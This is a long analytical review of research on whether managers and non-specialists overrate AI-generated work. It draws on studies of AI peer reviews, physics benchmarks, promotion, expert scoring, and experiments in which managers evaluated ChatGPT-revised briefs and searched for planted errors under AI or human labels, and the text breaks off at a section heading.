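The editors' expertise is harder to classify. They had read a great many reviews, but according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), they had not read the papers under review. Someone who has not read a paper can't tell whether a sharp criticism of it identifies a real mistake. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports that other researchers suspect the expert judges also did not know the papers' subjects. Erz is not a hostile critic, since he has used AI to review his own drafts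 for years and thinks it is excellent at the job. If the suspicion is right, the editors were specialists in reviewing but not in the content, and they could have been choosing reviews for their polish.

King and Worthington checked for that by comparing the claims in the reviews with the papers themselves. EconoTimes reports that 5.5 per cent of assessments of claims in the AI reviews found an error (57 of 1,039), compared with 15.9 per cent for the human reviews (152 of 956). An AI judge, GPT-5.5, also compared all the pairs. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the judge still chose the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs after it received the full papers. The AI reviews kept their lead when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in an AI style. On this evidence, the editors' high opinion of the AI reviews was mostly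 deserved, even though they could not have verified it themselves.

Scientists who knew the subjects gave a more mixed verdict. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 of them assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, point by point. The AI reviewers raised significant problems more often than the best human reviewer of each paper, but more of their points were incorrect. Overall, the scientists judged that GPT-5.2's review matched or beat the top-rated human one on nearly half of the papers. These specialists rated the AI highly, but they also caught errors that an editor who had not read the paper would have had trouble spotting.

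Two earlier comparisons cited by King and Worthington also disagree. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. The papers, the models and the quality of the human reviewers all differed, and any of these could explain the conflict.

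Someone who compares two reviews also cannot see what both missed. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted a methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 papers from leading journals and had four AI models review them. The worst model caught 17 per cent of the flaws and the best 60.5 per cent. Human reviewers miss serious errors too, so these figures do not show that human reviews are better. But a review can be well written and accurate in every statement and still fail at its main purpose of finding serious flaws, and the editors in the Harvard study could not tell when this happened.

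### When the answer key is wrong

Specialists can also underrate AI work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists that would each take a world expert about a day or less. The best AI agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right, for an average of under $3 each.

Several of the model's answers were first marked wrong but turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the physicists' solutions. Until someone rechecked those solutions, the specialists' standard underrated the AI, and an evaluator who knew no physics and simply believed the model would have been closer to the truth. Two other problems had not fully specified which conventions to use, so the researchers changed the key to accept more than one answer.

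In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks and found that some of the evaluations were broken and that the models were close to the maximum score.

According to Dunning, people undervalue a perfectly answered logic test because they treat their own answers as correct. The same may be true of specialists rating AI analysis. A specialist makes fewer mistakes than a non-specialist, but she can still mark down work that is better than hers.

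Physicists could settle these disputes by redoing the calculations. If a strategy consultant and an AI system disagree about whether a company should enter a market, no one can redo a calculation to find out which of them is wrong. Experts may underrate AI in such fields too, and their error would be much harder to detect.

### Specialists grading their own kind of work

Results from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, seem to be the opposite of the physics result. Its staff tested six models on tasks from their own jobs, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent against that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. *We tried to automate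 Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the leading models also averaged 65 per cent. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects.

In the research tasks, the staff found that the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. Non-specialists seem most likely to miss faults like these, which are not false statements. A reader has to know the earlier work to see that an idea is old, and has to understand the results to see that a summary leads with the wrong one.

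Epoch did not ask non-specialists to grade the same work, so the tests cannot show that a manager would have graded it higher. People may also be stricter when grading AI on tasks from their own jobs than when grading a colleague. Only a blind comparison with human work could rule that out.

Ratings also depend on the standard the rater applies. Two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch expects of a contractor. A manager who would otherwise have paid a contractor for that analysis has good reason to be satisfied with it, even if a colleague is right that it falls short of an employee's work.

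The physics and Epoch results are compatible because they concern different parts of analysis. Chandra and colleagues say that known methods can solve their problems, and that physicists also have to decide which questions to ask and turn them into calculations. In their test, someone had already done both. Much of the work at Epoch, as in most offices, is deciding what is worth calculating and which result to report.

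### When trusting the AI beats checking it

How often a generous non-specialist is wrong therefore depends heavily on how good the AI is at the task. A simple model shows how much. Suppose an AI system gets a share *a* of its answers right. A specialist who is right 95 per cent of the time works out each answer herself and rejects the AI's whenever it differs from hers. A non-specialist accepts everything. If the specialist and the AI make unrelated mistakes and never arrive at the same wrong answer, then

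specialist's errors = *a* × 0.05, and non-specialist's errors = 1 − *a*.

| AI answers that are right | Specialist's wrong verdicts per 100 | Non-specialist's wrong verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.0 | 40.0 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| 98% | 4.9 | 2.0 |

The specialist errs only by rejecting right answers, while the non-specialist errs only by accepting wrong ones. The specialist judges more accurately until the AI is right about 95 per cent of the time. Above that rate, when she disagrees with the AI, she is more often wrong than it is, and she would do better to recheck her work before rejecting the answer, as the physicists' corrections show.

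In the leakage study, by contrast, a high rating was usually a mistake. Anyone who accepted all 15 models in the notebooks would have been wrong about 11 of them, and it took knowledge of data science to see this.

A high rating is correct if it holds up against a check that the evaluator could not have made. King and Worthington compared the AI reviews' claims with the papers, and the results largely supported the editors' preference for those reviews. The academics' preference for AI theories was partly supported once the theories' predictions were tested. Neither group had seen this evidence before choosing, so people can be right to rate AI work highly even when their reasons are poor.

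Even when 98 per cent of the answers are right, though, the non-specialist in the model cannot tell which ones are wrong. He can accept that if all the answers matter equally, but if a wrong answer is the diagnosis for a seriously ill patient, or the figure on which a whole budget depends, he still needs someone who can find it.

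## Do managers know less about the work than the people who do it?

Whether managers know less about the work than their staff depends on how they became managers, though complaints about them usually assume that they do. Some did the same work until their promotion, and may have been the best on the team at it. Others are lapsed experts, who did the work years ago and whose skills have become dated as methods and tools changed. General managers never did the work, either because they came from another field or because they run several departments and trained in only one.

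The complaint fits general managers best. A newly promoted lawyer should see what is wrong with a bad contract as well as anyone on the team. It is less clear whether the complaint fits managers who were once experts but no longer practise, because judgement may or may not fade when practice stops.

### Whom firms promote

Sales is a convenient job for studying promotion because a salesperson's results show up in revenue. In *The Peter Principle* (2019), Benson, Li and Shue used records from 131 firms to test the old idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. The sample included 38,843 workers, of whom 1,553, or 4 per cent, became managers, according to Fin24's *Why the wrong people often get promoted* (2019).

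A worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15 per cent more likely to be promoted in a given month. New sales managers therefore tended to be better at selling than the colleagues who weren't promoted, contrary to the complaint that managers know less about the work than the people who do it.

Top sellers who were promoted were not better managers. Benson and colleagues measured managers by how much their subordinates' sales improved. Among those promoted, a manager who had sold twice as much beforehand added 7.5 per cent less. This doesn't mean that skill at selling makes people worse managers, because firms seem to have promoted weak sellers only when they showed unusual promise as managers, while top sellers were promoted with less promise.

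The study didn't measure how well managers judge sales pitches. A manager can be poor at planning and motivating and still know a good pitch from a bad one. If anything, firms that promote this way end up with managers who understand the work but are bad at the rest of the job.

The pattern weakens higher up. Firms gave less weight to a candidate's sales when choosing managers for larger teams, so the heads of those teams are less likely to owe their position to skill at the work. Some technical companies, including Microsoft and IBM, also let engineers rise in rank and pay without managing anyone, so managers there may well know less about the work than their most senior engineers.

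### Supervisors who could do the job

*Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2016) uses a 1990 survey of 6,298 young American workers, 68 per cent of whom said their supervisor had worked up through the ranks, or had started or owned the company. Rising through the ranks doesn't prove that a supervisor ever did the worker's job, so the share of supervisors who had never done it could be higher than the remaining 32 per cent.

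A British survey from 2000 provides more direct evidence. It asked 1,604 workers how true it was that their supervisor could do their job if they were away, on a scale from 1 (not at all true) to 4 (very true). The average was 2.5, but the answers varied widely. The standard deviation was 1.22, so about 61 per cent of workers must have chosen 1 or 4, and the average requires a fairly even split between the two. Roughly three in ten workers therefore thought their supervisor could not do their job at all, and about as many thought it very true that their supervisor could.

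These are workers' opinions, and workers may underestimate their bosses. The question is also about doing the work, and people can sometimes judge work they cannot do. For example, a boss who couldn't operate the payroll software might still spot a wrong total.

Artz and colleagues wanted to explain job satisfaction. British workers whose supervisor could certainly do their job scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than those whose supervisor could not do it at all. The difference fell to less than 0.2 points once the researchers controlled for whether supervisors knew their own jobs well. In American data that followed the same people over several years, workers were happier when they rated their supervisor as more competent, even if they had stayed in the same job. Because supervisors were not assigned at random, Artz and colleagues are cautious about calling this cause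 and effect.

Workers' satisfaction is a poor guide to how well their boss judges work. A competent boss may make workers more satisfied by giving better advice or assigning tasks more sensibly, and workers might be just as satisfied with a boss who praised everything.

### Former performers who judged like the public

The best evidence about lapsed experts comes from the circus, where performers devise new acts and managers decide which ones go into a show. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) tested which group was better at predicting what audiences would like. He studied 339 professionals from 43 countries, of whom 177 were creators, 120 were managers and 42 did both jobs, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*. Another 150 people from outside the circus took part.

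Each participant watched ten videos of acts and forecast how the public would respond, including what percentage would like the act and what percentage would share the video. Berg then showed each of 13,248 members of the public one of the videos. Viewers rated the act out of seven, and could share the video and give the performers part of a small cash bonus.

Creators forecast the success of other people's acts more accurately than managers did. The managers were no more accurate than laypeople. INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations*, whose author edits the journal that published the study, reports that they did worse than laypeople on one measure. Yet Berg told Lee (2016) that most of the managers had once been creators themselves. He concluded that people's taste may improve while they create acts and get worse once they manage.

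Creators lost their advantage when they judged their own acts. They overestimated them, and managers forecast better, as Berg explained in an interview with Abrahams (2021). We should therefore be careful with the common complaint from an employee that her manager wrongly prefers an AI draft to hers, because she is judging her own work too.

The managers also favoured conventional acts and undervalued unusual ones, some of which were the biggest hits. Berg tested no AI work, but a manager with the same habit would favour AI drafts wherever they are more conventional than human ones. That would be a kind of overrating, but it would have nothing to do with the manager being unable to perform.

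### Role or skill

Berg's explanation is that the two jobs involve different kinds of thinking. Creators first search widely for possible ideas (divergent thinking), then narrow the options by comparing them with what they already know (convergent thinking). Managers receive finished ideas and do only the narrowing, so they rely more on what has worked before.

He tested this in a laboratory by randomly assigning people to two roles. One group invented new products, and the other wrote criteria for judging new products. Everyone then ranked four product ideas that consumers had already rated. The inventors were significantly more likely to put the consumers' favourite first.

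The two groups were assigned at random, so they should have been equally skilled, and what they had just been doing must have caused the difference. Creators and managers can therefore differ in judgement without differing in skill, so a manager's bad judgement isn't enough to show that they don't understand the work.

However, the best of the four products was also highly novel, so anything that made people more open to novelty would have helped them. If consumers had preferred a conventional product, the group that wrote criteria might have done better. A short exercise is also weak evidence about the effects of a career. The published abstract, reproduced in the Baker Retailing Center's *Funded Phd Research*, says only that the creators' advantage "may be tied to" the mix of thinking in their role.

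Nobody assigned the circus jobs at random, so the performers who moved into management may always have had more conventional taste. The people who did both jobs scored between the creators and the managers. That fits Berg's account, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that people keep up with the craft while they perform and fall behind when they stop. To separate the two, a researcher would need to know how long ago each manager stopped performing and how much the art had changed since.

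Success can also damage people's judgement before they become managers. Berg found that creators lost their advantage over managers when their own poor ideas had succeeded, and INSEAD Knowledge reports that creators with a strong record of hits were especially bad at assessing acts, probably because of overconfidence. If circuses promote their most successful performers, as sales firms promote their best salespeople, some managers may have had poor judgement before they were promoted.

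Berg judged forecasts by how popular the acts were with audiences. A former acrobat might rate a technically superb act highly even though the public finds it dull, and Berg's measure would count that as a mistake. Forecasting an audience's taste is more like approving an advertisement than checking a contract, where a lapsed expert's knowledge of what goes wrong could still be very useful.

### Experts who give lower marks

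Managers who know the work well may differ from other evaluators in how harshly they judge it as well as how accurately. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues helped run a grant competition at an American medical school for research on hormone-related disease. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 for likely impact without knowing who had written them. The team measured how close a proposal was to an evaluator's own field by comparing its subject keywords with those of the evaluator's publications.

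Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. After adjusting for differences between proposals and for how harshly each evaluator marked in general, the most distant evaluators gave scores 0.86 points higher than the closest. Random assignment rules out the explanation that the distant evaluators happened to get better proposals.

Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators further from a proposal's field gave higher scores, and that their scores were no more scattered. If distance only made evaluators less sure of themselves, their scores should have been more scattered but no higher on average. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that anyone can see what a proposal promises, but only people who know the field notice why it might not work. This is very similar to the complaint about managers, although the study didn't involve AI. The same effect would lead a general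 manager to be too generous to both human and AI work.

Rivalry could also explain the lower scores, since a proposal in an evaluator's own field may compete with the evaluator for money and attention. Boudreau and colleagues doubt this because scores fell gradually as proposals got closer to the evaluator's field, with no sudden drop for the closest ones.

Nobody knew how good the proposals were, so the low marks could have been better informed or merely harsher. The evidence that the closest evaluators were more accurate is indirect. Their ranking differed from the ranking by everyone's average score by about 32 places per proposal. Removing their individual quirks widened the gap, but only among the best proposals. The researchers took this to mean that experts saw finer distinctions, but specialists who shared a prejudice could produce the same pattern. The chest X-ray experiments are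 better evidence that specialists can be more accurate, because those cases had right answers.

The medical researchers also gave much lower scores to the most novel proposals, regardless of how close they were to the field. They generate ideas for a living, so on Berg's account they should have been fairly open to novelty. Either doing creative work protects less against undervaluing novelty than the circus study suggests, or the most novel proposals really were worse.

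Even the evaluators in this study whose expertise was furthest from a proposal's subject were accomplished medical scientists, and the group averaged 101 publications. A marketing director would know much less about the subject, and the study cannot show whether she would score the proposal even higher.

### What "manager" hides in a study

A skill gap is most likely among general managers, especially senior executives, who oversee many kinds of work and can only have trained in a few. It is least likely where a firm promotes its best workers to lead small teams, as the sales firms did. HR or finance managers who review a document in their own field may know more about the subject than the person who drafted it. For lapsed experts, the gap probably depends on how much the work has changed since they stopped doing it, which none of these studies measured.

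The same manager can also be an expert in some of the work she reviews but not in the rest. For example, a former engineer who runs a company is an expert when she reads a design review but not when she reads a lease.

A study that treats all managers as non-specialists can miss real overrating. If 40 per cent of the managers in an experiment never did the work and mark AI reports two points too high, while the other 60 per cent are experts who mark them correctly, the average error is only 0.8 points. If the experts instead mark the reports one point too low, every manager is wrong but the average error falls to 0.2 points, and the researchers may report that managers mark AI work about right.

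The opposite mistake is to assume that results for non-specialists apply to all managers. The lay readers slightly preferred prompted AI prose, which may indicate how a logistics manager would judge a short story, but it is very weak evidence of how a publisher who spent ten years as an editor would judge one.

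## How do managers judge documents made with AI?

In two experiments, working managers judged business documents that AI had helped write or that researchers said it had written. In the first, managers at a consulting firm gave higher marks to briefs that analysts had revised with ChatGPT. In the second, HR and finance managers looked for planted errors, and on average they did about equally well whether the researchers named an AI tool or a human employee as the author. Neither result shows that managers overrate AI work, because the first experiment had no independent measure of the briefs' quality and the second changed only the label on the documents.

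### Briefs revised with ChatGPT

Researchers at the French business school HEC Paris ran the first experiment at a large consulting firm that restricted its staff's use of ChatGPT. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. The evaluators were mid-level managers in legal, audit and advisory roles attending a training session on generative AI. When a possible client invites bids for a project, managers like these often ask junior analysts to draft a research brief for the firm's pitch.

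The researchers hired two master's students with consulting experience to act as the analysts, and invented four clients. The students first wrote a brief for each client without AI. Each brief covered the client's problem, a proposed solution, how to carry it out, the expected results, the team and the timetable. The students then revised all four briefs with ChatGPT 3.5, using it however they liked. They entered 138 prompts and spent 38.5 hours producing the eight documents, each six to 11 pages long.

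The researchers split the managers at random between two classrooms. Each manager read the original and the revised version of one or two briefs, in random order. In only one classroom, the researchers disclosed in the survey which version the analysts had made with ChatGPT. Managers rated each version from one to seven on whether it described the problem accurately and clearly, was informative and proposed feasible solutions. They also estimated how many hours the analysts had spent on it, and said whether they thought the analysts had used ChatGPT.

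| | Source not disclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Managers who finished | 49 | 43 |
| Thought the revised version involved ChatGPT | 78% | 84% |
| Thought the original involved ChatGPT | 73% | 44% |
| Extra marks for the revised version | 0.39 | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Difference in estimated hours for the revised version | 8% more (not significant) | 27% fewer |

When ChatGPT use was not disclosed, the managers suspected it about as often in the original (36 of 49) as in the revised version (38 of 49). Beliefs about AI use therefore cannot explain why they rated the revised version 0.39 points higher, and the difference must come from the text. The gain is modest, about 0.4 standard deviations of the ratings.

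The data are too limited to establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the revised version lost its advantage once managers knew about ChatGPT. The advantage was 0.22 points smaller in the room where managers were told, but the standard error of that difference is 0.18, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of nearly 0.6 points to a small rise.

The managers did not seem overly impressed by ChatGPT as a technology. On average, they rated their worries about misinformation and leaks of confidential data at 4.6 out of five, and their likelihood of letting analysts use ChatGPT for each part of a brief at 2.5 out of five. Managers can evidently like a document made with ChatGPT and still be reluctant to let their staff use the tool.

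### One experiment, three sample sizes

People cite this experiment with three different numbers of managers. *GPT in the Loop*, an earlier paper from 2024 by Yang, Allen and colleagues, covers only the first training session, in June 2023. Of the 45 managers who signed up, 27 finished, and only 11 were in the room without disclosure. Those 11 suspected ChatGPT equally often in both versions, 77 per cent of the time.

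Those 11 managers also thought the firm's partners, its most senior members, were nine percentage points more likely to accept the revised version. This was the only one of four measures on which the revised version did significantly better. The managers did not rate it significantly more engaging or more likely to win over the client, and the share of its content they would have put in the pitch was, if anything, lower. Nobody asked any partners, so it is impossible to know whether the managers were right.

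The later paper's sample almost certainly includes these 27 people. Each of them read two briefs in two versions, which makes 108 ratings. Adding 65 managers who each read one brief in two versions would give exactly the later paper's totals of 92 managers and 238 ratings. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence. The press release from HEC Paris (2025) describes a study of 130 managers, but that is how many enrolled in the training, and 38 of them did not complete the experiment.

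The two papers also seem to disagree about disclosure because they measure different effects of it. The first reports that disclosure improved managers' evaluations, and the second that it removed the benefit of using ChatGPT. The first compares managers who knew the source with managers who didn't, and finds that those who knew would have used about 13 percentage points more of the content, whichever version they read. The second compares each manager's ratings of the two versions, which cancels out how harshly that manager rates in general. Disclosure could make managers more generous to both versions and still narrow the gap between them.

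### Whether the revised briefs deserved higher marks

The experiment cannot show that managers overrated the briefs, because the researchers did not establish how good the briefs were. The clients were fictitious, so no brief could win or lose a contract. The researchers also planted no errors and did not ask specialists in the clients' industries to mark the briefs. The managers' 0.39-point increase for the revised versions would be slightly too low if those versions were really half a point better, and entirely mistaken if they were no better.

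At least some of the improvement was probably real, because the students made each ChatGPT version by spending more time on a brief they had already finished. Yang and colleagues chose this design so that any difference between the versions would come from ChatGPT, but the extra work would also contribute. A fairer comparison would have had the students revise some briefs with ChatGPT and others without it, for the same length of time.

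The revised briefs also differed considerably from the documents people complain about. Two people with consulting experience wrote the first draft themselves and then decided which of ChatGPT's suggestions to keep. The complaint usually concerns work that an AI system produced and nobody competent checked. A manager who likes documents like the revised briefs might still be able to spot the faults in such work.

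Among some of the managers who knew the source, those more familiar with this kind of bidding favoured the ChatGPT version more. Each extra point on a five-point scale of familiarity went with a preference about 0.36 points stronger. If inexperience made managers overrate AI work, the less familiar managers should have favoured it more.

This result is weak evidence, though. It comes from 58 ratings by what must have been 19 managers. The researchers also selected these managers partly by their answers, keeping only those who estimated that the ChatGPT version took at least as long as the original. Managers reported their own familiarity with bidding, which may be a poor measure of how well they could judge the content. The study had no standard of quality, so the experienced managers may have been better at seeing a real improvement, or simply keener on ChatGPT.

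### Planted errors under three labels

The second experiment did have a standard, because the researchers planted the errors in the documents. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, recruited managers, directors and executives in HR and finance. Emma Wiles is at Boston University, and her co-authors work for the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The experiment took place in January 2026, according to the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026).

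The HR managers reviewed job descriptions and the finance managers reviewed budget documents. Each had 20 minutes to check up to five documents and flag anything wrong. Within each field, everyone saw the same drafts with the same errors, and only the introduction differed. It attributed the drafts to one of three sources:

- an AI tool that the manager had used
- ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to the manager and appeared on the department's organisation chart
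- Alex, a human employee in the same position.

Of the 1,261 managers who registered, 857 took part and 813 passed an attention check. All of them reviewed documents of this kind for work at least once a quarter, so they were much closer to domain experts than to managers who lack the skills to judge what they are reading.

Wiles and colleagues scored each manager with a measure called F1, which combines two others. Recall is the share of the planted errors that the manager flagged. Precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. The formula is

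F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 12 passages, eight of them correctly. Recall is 8/20, or 0.40, precision is 8/12, or 0.67, and F1 is 0.50. Flagging every line would give the manager perfect recall but very low precision, while flagging only one obvious mistake would give perfect precision but a recall of 0.05. F1 would be low in both cases, because it is high only when a manager finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms.

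When documents carried the AI-tool label, managers' recall averaged 0.41, precision 0.70 and F1 0.48. They missed about six in ten errors, even though they regularly handled documents of that type. The time limit must explain part of that, but busy managers also rush reviews at work. Managers probably do approve AI documents with mistakes in them, as some people complain.

The managers missed just as many errors when they thought a person had made them. Average F1 was 0.001 lower with the human label and 0.003 lower with the "AI employee" label than with the AI-tool label. The standard errors were about 0.02, so an average effect larger than about 0.04 in either direction is unlikely.

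Managers showed no sign of going easier on the AI tool than on the human employee, which is the most useful comparison for the complaint about managers. This was despite about nine in ten of those who saw the AI-tool label being excited about AI's potential to make them or their teams more productive. Managers weren't harder on the AI tool either, although about six in ten had said in the registration survey that they review AI-generated content more thoroughly. How carefully managers say they check AI work is a poor guide to how many errors they find.

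The experiment is a limited test of overrating. About a quarter of the managers who saw the AI-tool label later misidentified who had drafted the documents, which would weaken any effect of the label. The researchers also did not ask managers to score the documents out of ten, so the results measure how well managers checked the documents but not how highly they thought of them.

Comparing the labels also could not show the effect of polish, because all three groups read the same text. If fluent writing made the errors harder to notice, it did so equally for every group. A manager who treated AI and human authors equally in this experiment might still miss more errors in real AI documents, because the writing is smoother or the mistakes are harder to spot.

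### Firms that list AI agents as staff

The "AI employee" label did matter among managers who said their company listed AI agents on its organisation charts or on "work charts", which show who does which tasks. In the registration survey, 23 per cent of managers said this, and Wiles and colleagues analysed them separately.

| | All managers | AI agents not on the chart | AI agents on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
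| F1 with the AI-tool label | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Change with the "AI employee" label | −0.004 | +0.015 | −0.069 |
| Change with the human label | +0.001 | −0.014 | +0.052 |

The fall of 0.069 from 0.44 is about 16 per cent. When managers in these firms were asked to divide responsibility for the documents among everyone involved, they gave themselves about nine percentage points less with the "AI employee" label and gave the AI system about eight points more.

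These managers' other choices suggest that the label did not make them trust the work too much. Their likelihood of asking for a second reviewer was 72 per cent, compared with 50 per cent with the AI-tool label. Managers who thought the documents were excellent would have had less reason to ask for one.

Requesting another review was often the right decision. The experiment rewarded managers who requested one after catching fewer than half the errors, and penalised those who did so after catching more. In firms that list AI on their organisation chart, the "AI employee" label raised the share of managers who made the better choice by about 17 percentage points. Managers who saw the label checked the documents less well, but they were more likely to request another review when one was needed. Wiles offered a similar interpretation of their behaviour in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling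 your AI agent an employee*, saying, "It's not that they necessarily think it's so good".

Lack of skill cannot explain the drop either. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the managers who read about ALEX-3 should have been as capable as those who read about an AI tool. The labels changed the managers' idea of whose job it was to get the documents right.

The subgroup result is much less certain than the average one. If 23 per cent of the 713 managers with an F1 score came from firms with AI on the chart, the subgroup had about 165 managers, or 55 for each label. Firms also chose whether to put AI on their charts, and those that did were more often large, so some other feature of these workplaces could be responsible. Wiles and colleagues checked whether firm size, the technology industry or daily use of AI produced the same pattern, and none did.

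It also matters whether the researchers planned this comparison in advance, because dividing a sample in enough ways will eventually produce an effect. The draft calls the comparison the main subgroup analysis. The public part of the registration lists three ways of dividing the managers (by field, by how often they review work and by how often they use AI) but does not mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan is not public. One point in favour of the result is that error detection, requests for review and responsibility all shifted in ways that make sense if these managers saw the work as somebody else's.

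### How 16 per cent became 18

Press reports have usually presented the subgroup result as true of managers in general. In MIT Technology Review, O’Donnell's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) said that people caught 18 per cent fewer errors when work was attributed to an "AI employee". BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which summarises a Harvard Business Review article by members of the company's research institute, gives the same figure for a study of more than 1,200 managers. Neither mentions that the effect appeared only in firms that list AI on their organisation charts. Fortune (2026) reported that listing AI agents on charts was making human employees worse at their jobs, but the experiment varied only the label on the documents, not the charts.

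The figure of 18 per cent does not appear in the draft of March 2026. It may refer to recall, the share of errors that managers caught. In firms with AI on the organisation chart, recall fell by 7.1 points from 37 per cent, a drop of about 19 per cent. The figure of 16 per cent is for F1, a score that also counts false alarms. A manager in one of these firms would catch about seven errors out of 20 when the work was labelled as coming from an AI tool, and about six when it was labelled as coming from an "AI employee".

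Other accounts are more careful. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, written for a research centre at MIT, Krass explains that most of the differences were not statistically significant and gives the 16 per cent figure only for the subgroup. HCAMag does the same for a newer version of the paper, published in July 2026 with the subtitle *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, and reports that the effect is still about 16 per cent and confined to firms with AI on the chart.

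A second misreading bears more directly on whether managers favour AI. According to The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), managers missed errors in an AI employee's documents that other managers caught when they thought a human had done the work. This pattern appeared at firms with AI on the chart, where managers caught the most errors when the work was labelled as human. Across all the managers, the number of errors caught did not differ meaningfully between the AI employee and human labels.

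### Who gets the credit

A manager can also judge a document correctly but misjudge how much of it to credit to AI. In the HEC Paris experiment, managers who knew which brief involved ChatGPT estimated that it had taken 27 per cent fewer hours than the original. The revised version had taken longer, since it included all the work on the original. The managers' estimates were poor in any case, averaging nearly 16 hours per brief, while Yang and colleagues put the real time for an original at about four.

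*AI in the Workplace* (Hudspeth, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at Georgia State University, examines how managers credit an employee who uses AI. Experienced managers evaluated an employee who had started using AI at work. Some first read news articles describing AI as reliable, and others read articles describing it as unreliable. Half of each group then learned that the employee had performed well, and the other half learned that the employee had performed badly.

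Managers who had read that AI was reliable expected more from the employee. When the employee did well, they gave AI more of the credit, while managers who had read that AI was unreliable gave more of it to the employee. Both groups still gave the employee a good evaluation. When the employee did badly, what managers had read made no significant difference to how they divided the blame.

Hudspeth told the managers in this study how the work had turned out, so they did not have to judge whether it was good. The results therefore don't show whether managers can see the flaws in an AI document. They do suggest that managers can overrate AI in another way, by correctly recognising good work but giving the software credit that belongs to the person who used it. Hudspeth warns that managers who do this repeatedly may conclude that AI alone is enough and lay off the people who produced the good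 work.

A manager with expert knowledge of the work could make that mistake just as easily, since the finished document does not show who contributed what. The mistake is closer to Aaron Levie's worry about chief executives who never see the follow-up work than to Ed Zitron's claim that managers do not know what good work looks like. However, Hudspeth's experiment cannot show that the managers gave AI too much credit, because the employee was imaginary and there was no correct division of credit to compare their answers with.

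### Marketing executives and an AI's scores

*AI as an Employee* (Meng, 2024) is the registration for a Peking University trial in which about 90 senior marketing executives would each score between 20 and 50 creative works. All the executives would see the average score that junior staff had given each work, and half would also see a score from an AI system. Meng planned to measure the executives' final scores and how long they took to decide.

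The registry gives the planned dates as 29 July to 8 August 2024 but contains no results, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere.

Even with results, the trial would answer a different question, because AI would be evaluating the creative works and the registration gives no indication that it made any of them. The trial could show how far executives move their scores towards an AI system's evaluation, which is closer to research on executives who receive AI advice. It would not show whether those changes were mistakes unless someone also measured the works' quality, for instance by sales from the campaigns.

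### The missing comparison

We found no study in which managers and domain experts judged the same AI-made work. Researchers have compared experts with ordinary readers on fiction, with other doctors on chest X-rays, and with reviewers from nearby fields on medical research plans. The experiments with managers had no separate group of experts. Yang and colleagues suggested that future research examine how expertise affects the way people evaluate AI-made content.

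Nobody has yet shown whether managers rate AI documents higher than people who do that kind of work do. The HEC Paris result cannot settle this, because the junior analysts might have preferred the revised briefs as much as the managers did.

Both experiments could easily be extended. The eight HEC Paris briefs presumably still exist, and specialists in the clients' industries could mark them without knowing which ones involved ChatGPT. If the specialists also preferred the revised versions by about 0.4 points, the managers would have judged the improvement correctly. If the specialists saw no improvement, or noticed mistakes that ChatGPT had introduced, the managers would have overrated the revised versions.

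The documents from the planted-error experiment could be used for an even better test. If the HR managers also checked the budgets and the finance managers also checked the job descriptions, the experiment would be close to the ideal study, in which managers judge work inside and outside their own field. A manager who judged AI work more leniently only outside her own field would be doing what the complaint describes. To test the effect of polish as well, the researchers would have to include real AI documents, with the errors AI systems make.

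The researchers may already have some of the evidence. Before the main experiment, every manager checked a short document for errors, and the researchers used the scores only to make their estimates more precise. They could now test whether the managers with the lowest scores were the ones who caught fewer errors when the label named AI. However, the scores measure skill at checking documents rather than producing them.

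## Is it lack of skill, or how managers respond to AI as a source?

Even if managers do overrate AI work, lack of skill may not be the reason. Researchers have tested whether managers trust AI more than they trust people, know too little about how AI systems fail, or gain too little from checking. Any of these could lead a manager to accept bad AI work even if she could have done the work well herself.

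For each explanation, the table gives a change that should alter her judgement if the explanation is right.

| Explanation | What should change her judgement of AI work |
|---|---|
| She lacks skill at the task | Giving her work from the field she trained in |
| She trusts AI as a source | Telling her that a person did the same work |
| She knows too little about AI | Teaching her how AI systems fail, but nothing about the task |
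| She gains little from checking | Making her pay for the errors she misses |

Several of these explanations can apply to the same manager. Someone who cannot check a contract has more reason than a lawyer to rely on its drafter's reputation.

### Executives who preferred AI advice

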